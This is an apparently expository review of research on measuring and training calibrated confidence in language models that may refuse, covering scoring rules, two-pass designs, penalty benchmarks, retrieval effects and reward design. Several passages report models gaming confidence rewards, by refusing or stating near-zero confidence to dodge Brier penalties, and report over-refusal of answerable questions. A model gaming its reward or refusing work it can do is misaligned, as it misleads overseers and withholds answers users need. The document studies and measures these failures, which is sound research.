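The remaining option is to count each refusal as a response and grade it correct if the question is unanswerable and wrong otherwise. Then 20 of the 30 refusals (66.7%) are correct, compared with a stated confidence of 80%, and ECE is 0.18 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.667) = 0.22.

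| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE if the system refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals left out | 0.257 | 0.296 | 0.5 | Undefined |
| Refusals as zero-confidence errors | 0.18 | 0.207 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Refusals graded as responses | 0.22 | 0.279 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The zero-confidence method is easy to game. A system that refuses all 100 questions gets a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. If the system refused a random half of the questions it now answers, its ECE would halve to 0.09, although it would be no better at judging whether its answers are correct.

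This method also inflates AUROC. The system states 90% confidence whether its answer is right or wrong, so its confidence can't separate the two, yet AUROC is 0.77 because the method adds 30 errors that have zero confidence by definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) argue for separating refusals from confident errors, because only a refusal warns the reader. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers and found that the detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Of the 24 published authors on the subject they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should make this distinction, but only 4 had made it in their own work.

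If a developer uses such a score as a training reward, the model may learn to game it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Suppose the model is rewarded only for a low Brier penalty. If it has a 90% chance of being right, its expected penalty is at least 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when it tries to answer correctly. If it refuses, or gives an answer it knows is wrong, and states a confidence near zero, the penalty is close to zero.

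Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. With a chance p of being right and honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is always above zero and rises with p, so the model gains by trying. The balance matters, however. If the Brier penalty counted double, the expected reward would be 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, and giving up would again pay on hard questions. Tan and colleagues report that models did game rewards of the faulty kind on practical datasets, but only on some questions.

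Grading refusals as responses makes the scores harder to game, but a system can still do it. A system that refuses everything at 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.40, because only 40% of its refusals are right. If it learned to state 40% confidence instead, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.24, better than the 0.279 of the original system, which tries to answer. The problem would still show in its accuracy, which is 40%, compared with 65% for the original system.

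Grading refusals as responses is still the best of these methods for a system that may refuse, provided the tester also reports coverage and accuracy for each type of question. The tester should also report ECE separately for answers and refusals. In this example, the answers are overconfident by about 26 points and the refusals by about 13. The same scoring works for private information if "should withhold" replaces "unanswerable". Leaving refusals out gives the right figure for someone who has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it, but it can't fairly compare two systems that refuse different questions, because each is graded only on the questions it chose to answer.

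### Forcing an answer first

This scoring counts all ten refusals of answerable questions as mistakes. Some over-refusals clearly are mistakes, such as those caused by irrelevant documents (see the next section). But if the model's best guess would have been wrong on six of the ten questions, refusing those six spared the user six errors. A tester can find this out only by getting the model to guess.

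Psychologists faced the same problem in studying human memory. A witness who is allowed to say "I don't remember" may make few mistakes because they judge their memory well or because they say very little. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, addressed this with a two-pass design. On the first pass, people must answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. On the second, they may withhold answers, and they are rewarded for each right answer they give and penalized for each wrong one. The first pass measures monitoring, which is how well people judge their own answers. Comparing the two passes measures control, which is how people use that judgment to decide what to report.

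Suppose four assistants each get 60 of 100 questions right when they have to answer. Three of them each state 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. The fourth states 60% confidence on every answer.

| | AUROC, first pass | Answers given, second pass | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds its 30% answers | 0.81 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
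| Withholds nothing | 0.81 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Withholds half at random | 0.81 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| States 60% every time and withholds half at random | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The two assistants that withhold answers at random look identical on the second pass. The first pass shows that one of them stated lower confidence in doubtful answers, even though it didn't use that confidence to decide which answers to withhold. A developer could fix that assistant with a rule that refuses whenever it states 30%, but no such rule would help the assistant that always states 60%.

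Koriat and Goldsmith found that people were substantially more accurate when they were free to withhold answers than when they had to answer, though they generally gave fewer right answers. Both effects depended on how strong the incentive for accuracy was and how well people monitored their answers. In a later chapter, Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) added that people can make an answer vaguer instead of withholding it. An assistant that isn't sure of an exact time might similarly say "Thursday afternoon". A tester should decide in advance whether such an answer counts as right.

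Zong and colleagues use the two passes in the opposite order. The model first answers or refuses, and if it refuses, it must then give a best guess. This saves a call to the model on every question it answers. But the option to refuse is already in the context when the model states its confidence, and after responding "I don't know" it may give a low number just for consistency. Forcing the answer first, in a prompt that doesn't mention refusal, avoids both problems.

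With either order, the tester can count how many errors the refusals prevented. Zong and colleagues define three measures:

error capture = share of wrong answers that the model withheld

correct-answer retention = share of right answers that the model gave

J = error capture + correct-answer retention − 1

The assistant that withholds the answers it gives with 30% confidence withholds 35 of its 40 wrong answers (87.5%) and keeps 45 of its 60 right ones (75%), so J is 0.625. Withholding at random gives an expected J of zero. Refusing everything also gives zero, because it withholds all the right answers along with the wrong ones. J is a rescaled version of the refusal AUROC calculated in the previous section for Graphiti, Mem0 and REMem, but it measures how well refusals separate the model's wrong guesses from its right ones, rather than unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

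When the system answers from a store, the model should see the same retrieved records on both passes, so that retrieval can't cause a difference between the passes. Any forced answer to an unsupportable question counts as wrong. Forced answers also let a tester complete the coverage curve. The system in the scoring example answered only 70 of its 100 questions, so a tester needs its guesses on the other 30 to plot its accuracy at 80% coverage.

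### Tests that state a penalty

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and a refusal scores 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than refusing when this is above zero, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Tan and colleagues note that a penalty of t / (1 − t) sets the threshold at t. More generally, if a right answer earns R points, a wrong answer loses L and a refusal earns G, the threshold is (L + G) / (R + L).

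*No Special K!* (2007) used penalties for wrong answers to study how people decide which questions to answer from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Its low-incentive condition deducted 0.25 points for each wrong answer. If a right answer earned one point, the confidence threshold for answering was 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among five options.

Berman and Deng (2026), in *Good Memory Has ECC*, applied the idea to vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text. In their benchmark, ECCBench, a model reads or watches a long stream, usually of numbers or letters, and is then asked whether a short sequence appeared in it. The correct answer is yes for about half of the sequences.

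In one condition a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 25%. In the other a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, which raised that threshold to 80%. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so a model should answer everything in the 25% condition, even if it is guessing, and refuse in the 80% condition unless it remembers the stream well.

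Berman and Deng use two measures. Responsiveness is the drop in coverage from the low penalty to the high one. Selectivity is how much more accurate the model was on the questions it still answers than on those it drops. For example, a model that clearly remembers 40 of 100 sequences and guesses at the rest should answer all 100 in the 25% condition and only 40 in the 80% condition, for a responsiveness of 60 points. It would be right on all 40 questions it kept and about half of those it dropped, so its selectivity would be about 50 points.

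The tested models fell far short of this. None refused much more often when the penalty rose, and many refused more often in the 25% condition, where refusing made no sense. Most were somewhat selective, since the few questions they refused tended to be ones they had got wrong. Many still averaged below zero in the 80% condition, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. For instance, a model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point.

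In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this looks like some monitoring and very little control. But ECCBench measures calibration from answers alone, with no confidence ratings from these models, so it can't show how unsure they were. A forced first pass would show that. The main experiments also used openly available models and material quite unlike a user's notes, though Berman and Deng report the same main findings for closed models on a more predictable set of streams.

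Zong and colleagues had more success in changing how often a model refused. In their I-CALM prompt, they ask the model for its confidence, state payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for refusing, and list a few principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering is better than refusing only when the model is more than 70% likely to be right. They tested the prompt on PopQA without a store and removed one part at a time.

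| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Each part of the prompt improved the choice of which questions to refuse. Unexpectedly, without the request for confidence, the model refused three quarters of the questions, including many it could have answered. If the model had answered only when its chance of being right was at least 70%, no more than about 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but it didn't meet that threshold even with the full prompt.

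The payoffs worked mainly because they included a reward for refusing. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moved the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but error capture barely changed, from 48.1% to 47.4%. (These runs appear to have left out the principles.) Raising the reward for refusing from 0.4 to 40 increased error capture to 77.6%. At that reward, refusing always scores higher than answering, yet the model still answered 67.7% of the questions it would have got right. GPT-5 mini seems to have used the payoffs as a rough cue for how cautious to be, without calculating the threshold they implied.

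Telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had inconsistent effects. Coverage was 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Coverage under any one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much a model knows or how well it judges its knowledge.

### Using stated confidence to trigger refusal

If a model doesn't adjust its refusals to how harmful an error would be, software can do it instead. The software asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and refuses whenever the confidence is below L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer if a correct one scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. This works only if stated confidence tracks correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model will keep its answer than to whether the answer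 is correct.

The experiment follows the forced-then-free design, in which a model first answered a question and rated its confidence without being told it could refuse. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the same confidence ratings, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would commit to it.

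Stated confidence usually predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness. Across eight models, four datasets and several prompt versions, its AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for commitment than for correctness. In the four models that reason before answering, the difference was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset pairs. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

A gap like this doesn't by itself show that stated confidence reflects anything besides an estimate of correctness. The assistant that withholds exactly its 30% answers is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence predicts refusals with an AUROC of 1.0 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, a gap of 0.19. Any model that refuses when its confidence is below a cutoff will show the same pattern.

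Kumaran therefore ran a second test on the four models that didn't reason first. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, and tested what the remainder could still predict. He then did the reverse. The table gives the median AUROC across eight model-dataset combinations, for confidence stated on a ten-label scale.

| | Correctness | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
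| Stated confidence, without what it shares with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without what it shares with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. This is much stronger evidence than the gap, though it depends on the assumption that token probability captured most of the information the model had about its own correctness. That assumption seems reasonable for these models, whose token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. It is doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations that Kumaran could compare.

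Experiments on the models' internal states also support this. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the internal state just after the model had answered, before it saw the prompt offering a refusal, predicted whether it would later commit or refuse with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the internal state in a direction specific to low stated confidence, the model refused more often.

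Stated confidence still has some use as a trigger for refusal. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though often only slightly, and the models refused more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination. Zong and colleagues also tested a trigger directly. They ranked answers by stated confidence and kept enough of the top ones to match the coverage of I-CALM, where the model itself chose whether to answer.

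| J at equal coverage | Cutoff on stated confidence | Model's own choice with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The cutoff did far better than refusing at random, which would give a J of zero, and for GPT-5 mini it beat the model's own choice. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved on the cutoff by an average of 28.7%, but that figure averages percentage changes, and most of it comes from Llama, the weakest of the three models.

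Kumaran's result suggests that a cutoff on stated confidence will mostly remove answers that the model would have withdrawn if asked, and will offer less protection against wrong answers that it would keep. A tester can measure this by keeping only the answers that the model commits to on the second pass and computing the AUROC of stated confidence among them. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, a cutoff adds almost nothing beyond letting the model decide when to refuse.

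Where token probabilities are available, it makes sense to use them alongside stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and rescaled token probability each helped predict refusals even when the other was known, and token probability predicted correctness better. A cutoff on stated confidence is also useful only if the number varies. Gemma 4 gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one dataset, so a cutoff could hardly separate them. In the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, stated confidence was nearly unrelated to whether the model chose to pass on a question.

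All of these experiments tested general knowledge or reasoning, without a store of records. A model that has just read a relevant record may be more likely to commit to its answer, whether or not the record is accurate, but no one has yet used Kumaran's design to test this. For private facts, a trigger would need to use the model's confidence that it should withhold the fact, because its confidence in the answer can be high whether or not it should share it.

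## How retrieved documents change confidence

A model should become more confident when a retrieved passage contains the answer, because it is then more likely to be right. The model's confidence becomes misleading when a passage raises it without improving the answer. Ordinary retrieval mixes these two effects because some searches find the answer and others don't, so researchers have measured confidence both with real search engines and with passages they chose or wrote themselves.

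### Confidence with an ordinary search engine

Liu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from four public datasets, giving them three Wikipedia passages for each question. Some runs retrieved the passages by keyword and others by meaning. The models reasoned step by step, then stated an answer and a confidence. Averaged over the datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and search method.

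ECE differed greatly between the datasets in that average. It was 0.17 to 0.27 on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA and 0.57 to 0.76 on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining facts.

These figures show that the models were badly calibrated with retrieval, but not that retrieval was the cause. The team also ran the models without passages, using a plain prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The table compares those runs with retrieval runs that used the same prompt.

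| Average ECE | No passages | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

Retrieval lowered the average ECE in all eight comparisons, by 6 to 16 points, and raised AUROC in seven of them. StrategyQA was the only dataset on which ECE tended to rise, usually by a little.

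Liu and colleagues suggest that passages on the right subject may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the models were already overconfident, and retrieval raised their accuracy closer to the confidence they already stated. The improvement may also be limited to stated confidence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Soudani and colleagues in which most other confidence signals had a higher ECE with retrieval than without it.

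### Adding one kind of passage at a time

To find out which passages cause the harm, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a gold passage alone, then the same gold passage with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two extra passages were either both counterfactual, both related to the topic but unhelpful, or both irrelevant. The table averages the results over the four datasets and three positions for the gold passage.

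| | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two related passages | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two counterfactual passages | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Counterfactual passages harmed calibration by far the most. On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, where the team also plotted average confidence, these passages raised ECE by 31.6 points for Llama and 35.1 points for the DeepSeek model. Average confidence stayed about the same as with a single uncontested passage, so the models must have been wrong far more often.

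One question asked which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The gold passage named Rigel VII, and the counterfactual passages named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama noted the conflict, answered Omicron Persei 8 because that passage seemed to state it most directly, and gave 80% confidence. Confidence near 33% would have been more sensible, since the three passages named different planets and there was no good reason to prefer one.

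The conflict is worse for yes-or-no questions, because both counterfactual passages support the same wrong answer and outnumber the gold passage. On StrategyQA, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.29 when the gold passage came first, so it was usually more confident when it was wrong. Putting the gold passage last raised this to 0.40, still worse than chance.

This test is severe because a search of Wikipedia will seldom return two detailed arguments for a false answer. A document store that keeps old versions of a company's rules could produce a similar conflict more often, although dates on the documents might help the model choose.

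The related and irrelevant passages raised ECE by only 1 to 7 points but lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.14. Average confidence also rose on the two plotted datasets, even though the extra text contributed nothing to the answer. The AUROC changes are less certain than the ECE changes because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and a model that has read a gold passage gives few wrong answers.

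Liu and colleagues then removed the gold passage and gave Llama only unhelpful or misleading text:

| Passages given to Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Related only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Llama's ECE with related or irrelevant passages was about half the 0.538 it had with no passages. The prompts may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Llama lowered its confidence when the passages clearly didn't contain an answer. Refusals could also explain part of the improvement, because the grading rule would count "I don't know, 0%" as a perfectly calibrated error, which lowers ECE and raises AUROC, as the previous section showed.

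### One supporting document among ten

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, where models become "extremely well-calibrated" when at least one document supports the answer. They tested two models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, a Llama model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese, on simple factual questions that one document could answer.

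In the main comparison, each question came with ten documents. In one condition none of them supported the answer, and in another exactly one did. The team used search to pick unsupportive documents that resembled the question in wording and meaning. The paper calls these documents irrelevant, but because of how they were chosen, many were probably closer to what Liu and colleagues call related.

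The team measured confidence in several ways and excluded refusals. For stated confidence, they varied whether the model gave the number with its answer or in a later turn, and whether it offered one answer or five. The table gives Brier scores.

| | English, no support | English, one supporting document | Chinese, no support | Chinese, one supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
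| Stated with the answer, one answer | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Stated in a later turn, one answer | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Stated with the answer, five answers | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Stated in a later turn, five answers | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.412 |

The conclusion fits agreement between samples, which improved greatly in both languages, but the results for stated confidence were mixed. Of its eight comparisons, two improved greatly, four changed by less than 0.015 and two got clearly worse. In the worst case, the score rose from 0.165 to 0.412 after the model received a supporting document.

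Some of these numbers also look unstable. When the team added ten more unsupportive documents to the English questions, the score for confidence stated with a single answer improved from 0.208 to 0.042, while agreement between samples hardly changed. Extra unhelpful text shouldn't produce such an improvement.

Even the two large improvements should be interpreted carefully, because a Brier score falls when a model gets nearly everything right. With one supporting document, Qwen answered 86.3% of questions correctly, apparently on the same Chinese question set. A constant confidence of 86% would score 0.118. Qwen's stated confidence scored 0.119 and 0.122 in the single-answer formats, so it was no better than repeating the average accuracy. Agreement scored 0.078, so it did add information.

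### Refusals and displaced knowledge

Leaving out refusals also means that the two conditions cover different questions. Qwen refused 36% of questions when no document supported an answer and none when one did. Zhou and colleagues later calculated an overall Brier score that includes refusals. Qwen's overall score fell from 0.325 to 0.079 when a supporting document was present, compared with a drop from 0.261 to 0.078 for agreement without refusals. In this case, excluding refusals made the unsupportive documents look less harmful than they were.

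The exclusion may have had a similar effect on the odd English result. If Llama refused the questions that were hardest for it when it had no support, the rest would have been easier to judge, which could help explain the good score of 0.139.

The team emphasizes over-refusal. To measure it, they first identified the questions each model could usually answer from memory. The Qwen figures below cover only those questions.

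| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten unsupportive documents | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| One supporting document among ten | 99% | 1% | 0% |

Over-refusal was a serious problem, but wrong answers were more common. Half the time, the unsupportive documents led Qwen to give a wrong answer even though it knew the right one. For public facts like these, answering from memory would have been much better than refusing or giving a wrong answer.

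A rule that discourages refusal might therefore recover some of the 36%, but it would not affect the 50% and could turn refusals into wrong answers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which documents each study starts with. Liu and colleagues start with only a gold passage, so the passages they add can do little except distract the model, and calibration gets worse. Zhou and colleagues start with ten unsupportive documents, and calibration improves when they replace one of them with a document that supports the answer.

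The data from Liu and colleagues show both effects. Llama's ECE was 0.09 with the gold passage alone, 0.14 to 0.16 with the gold passage and unhelpful ones, and 0.26 to 0.27 with only the unhelpful passages.

The kind of unhelpful document also matters. Zhou and colleagues chose documents that failed to support the answer, but they didn't use passages written to argue for a false one, which caused the largest errors in Liu and colleagues' study. They also explained their results mainly through agreement between samples, while Liu and colleagues measured stated confidence. The findings are compatible, because agreement can track correctness when a document helps even if stated confidence doesn't.

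A tester needs to know how often retrieval succeeds. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence, and is right 90% of the time when retrieval finds a gold passage and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If retrieval succeeds on 80% of questions, overall accuracy is 76% and the model is 9 points overconfident. If retrieval succeeds on 40%, accuracy is 48% and the same model is 37 points overconfident. A tester should report calibration separately for questions with and without a gold passage, because a single figure mostly reflects how often retrieval succeeded.

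### Agents that choose their own searches

In the studies above, the model received its documents in one batch, whereas a search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that the 2025 papers on two web-agent benchmarks, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, reported higher calibration errors for agents with tools than for models alone.

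Xuan and colleagues asked whether this happens with every tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, without a tool, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The tool was search for trivia questions and a program that runs code for mathematics.

The team measured average confidence on the questions that the model missed in all three settings. The questions are therefore the same in each setting, so the average can't rise merely because a better system has corrected its less confident errors.

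| | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions, confidence on shared errors | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA, confidence on shared errors | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, confidence on shared errors | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
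| MATH-500, accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| MATH-500, confidence on shared errors | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence on these errors, and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues conclude that search makes calibration much worse. But calibration also depends on accuracy, and on Natural Questions the trained model was right almost three times as often as the model without search.

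The team doesn't report ECE for the model without tools, but subtracting accuracy from confidence on the shared errors gives an estimate. For the trained models, this estimate is within about 3 points of the reported ECE in all five cases it covers. On Natural Questions, for example, the estimate is 0.517 and the reported value is 0.528.

| Estimated overconfidence, in points | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
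|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72 | 56 | 52 |
| HotpotQA | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2024 | 85 | 87 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | 81 | 85 | 68 |
| MATH-500 | 34 | 43 | 12 |

On Natural Questions, search probably improved calibration by about 20 points. It could have increased expected calibration error only if the model's average confidence without search was below 68%, which is unlikely because the model stated 88% confidence on questions it got wrong. On HotpotQA, accuracy and confidence rose by similar amounts, so calibration changed little. On mathematics, letting an untrained model run code seems to have made calibration worse, because accuracy fell more than confidence did.

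The experiment does show that search made the model more confident in the answers it still got wrong. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from about 85 to 57 per 100, but a user would have had even less warning about those that remained. The trained model's AUROC was only 0.60, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers to check.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to their feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as evidence that it is right. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback because the two tools came with different questions and different training. A further experiment could have the search tool report when no result answers the query and check whether confidence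 falls.

All the models in the experiments described here have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to current frontier models. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their training method needs access to a model's weights. Anyone who can prompt a frontier model could repeat their measurements of stated confidence, which don't need that access.

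### Training a model to allow for bad passages

Liu and colleagues' training method, NOVA, teaches a model to judge retrieved passages before it states a confidence. The model labels each passage by how well the passage answers the question. It then ignores irrelevant passages and follows the fallback rule described earlier.

To make training examples, each model answered HotpotQA questions 16 times with different mixes of passages. Software kept the responses that labeled the passages correctly and followed the rules. For each question, it then chose the response with the smallest Brier penalty. After further filtering, 1,945 of 96,000 responses remained for each model.

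Choosing the smallest penalty may have a drawback. If a model gets a question right only once in 16 attempts and happens to state 100% confidence that time, that lucky attempt can become a training example. Calibration still improved in every setting the team tried. The table shows ECE averaged over the four models.

| | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt, no training | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three written passages | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.296 |
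| Five written passages | 0.277 | 0.229 | 0.198 |
| Real passages, keyword search | 0.464 | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| Real passages, search by meaning | 0.492 | 0.399 | 0.300 |

Training used only HotpotQA questions and written passages, but the gains extended to the other three datasets and were larger with real search results. However, all four datasets consist of public-knowledge questions, and an ECE of 0.30 is still poor. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory.

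Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about 40% to 60% of the improvement. Training on the same answers and confidence figures but without the reasoning did no better on average than the plain prompt, at least with three written passages. This suggests that the models benefited from examining the passages, not just from seeing lower numbers.

Better calibration didn't always improve accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while the other models gained 1 to 2. In the *Simpsons* example, the trained Llama identified the conflict, discarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. Its Brier penalty fell from 0.64 to 0.01, but it had rejected the correct answer and made up the name of a planet. If the question had been about a private matter that the model couldn't answer from its weights, reporting the conflict would have been more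 useful.

### Rewarding confidence in search agents

Xuan and colleagues added confidence to the reward during reinforcement learning. Their first version, described in the previous section, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If a model states its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p². This is always positive but can be too small to guide training, as when p is 0.2 and the expected reward is 0.04. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues regard this as reward hacking.

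They then changed the reward so that even the least confident right answer earns at least one point, and no wrong answer earns more than zero:

right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − c)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × c²

If both weights are 1, the expected reward becomes p + p², or 0.24 when p is 0.2. This creates a much stronger incentive to look for the right answer. Honest confidence remains the best choice only if the two weights are equal, because unequal weights would reward overstating or understating confidence.

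The team trained three models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with this reward and also tested them on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 questions not used in training. The table compares these models with models that received the usual search training.

| | ECE, Natural Questions | ECE, SimpleQA-verified | Accuracy, SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.610 → 0.192 | 34.8% → 36.6% |
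| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.441 → 0.150 | 40.7% → 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.287 → 0.106 | 42.2% → 41.8% |

The gains were at least as large on the new questions, and accuracy barely changed. AUROC also rose, from 0.702 to 0.763 for the smallest model. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order could not have produced that increase. Xuan and colleagues also report better calibration when the agents searched the live web instead of an old copy of Wikipedia.

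After training, the smallest model may have stated only 0% or 100% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were almost identical, at 0.303 and 0.303 on Natural Questions and 0.192 and 0.191 on SimpleQA-verified, and the two measures coincide when every stated confidence is either 0% or 100%. If so, its accuracy and AUROC imply that answers stated at 100% on Natural Questions were right about 65% of the time. The model would have learned to sort its answers into two groups, which would help users decide what to check, but they couldn't take the stated percentages literally.

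The same reward also improved calibration with code. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, so calibration was still very poor on the harder AIME problems.

### Training that also changes refusals

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from five retrieved passages or refuse. They used the average token probability of the response as their confidence signal, so the results don't show whether a model's stated numerical confidence would improve.

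A right answer earns about one point and a wrong one loses at least one, with a Brier penalty added in both cases. The reward for refusing depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Suppose six other attempts gave answers, of which one was right and five were wrong. Starting from no assumption about the model's accuracy on this question, the method calculates a 94% probability that it is below one half. It converts that probability q into a reward:

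refusal: 0.5 × (2q − 1)

The refusal earns about 0.44 points. If five of the six answers had been right, q would be 6% and refusing would lose 0.44 points. The training therefore discourages refusals on questions the model can usually answer, and nobody has to label those questions in advance.

Average ECE across two models and three datasets fell from 0.349 to 0.242, a reduction of 30.8%. But the calculation covers only the questions a model answered, and training changed which ones those were. The published scores make it possible to work out what Llama-3-8B did with every 100 Natural Questions:

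| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |

Compared with the prompt, CalibraRL removed two thirds of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer per 100 questions. But the same model answered 49.5 per 100 correctly when its training gave it no reason to refuse, so with CalibraRL it probably still refused many questions it could have answered.

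The change in coverage also affects how to interpret the lower ECE. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose 26 points, from 43% to 69%, while ECE fell only 12.5 points, from 0.318 to 0.193. If the remaining calibration error was mostly overconfidence, average confidence must have increased. Calibration improved because Llama refused questions it would have got wrong, not because it was more cautious in the answers it gave.

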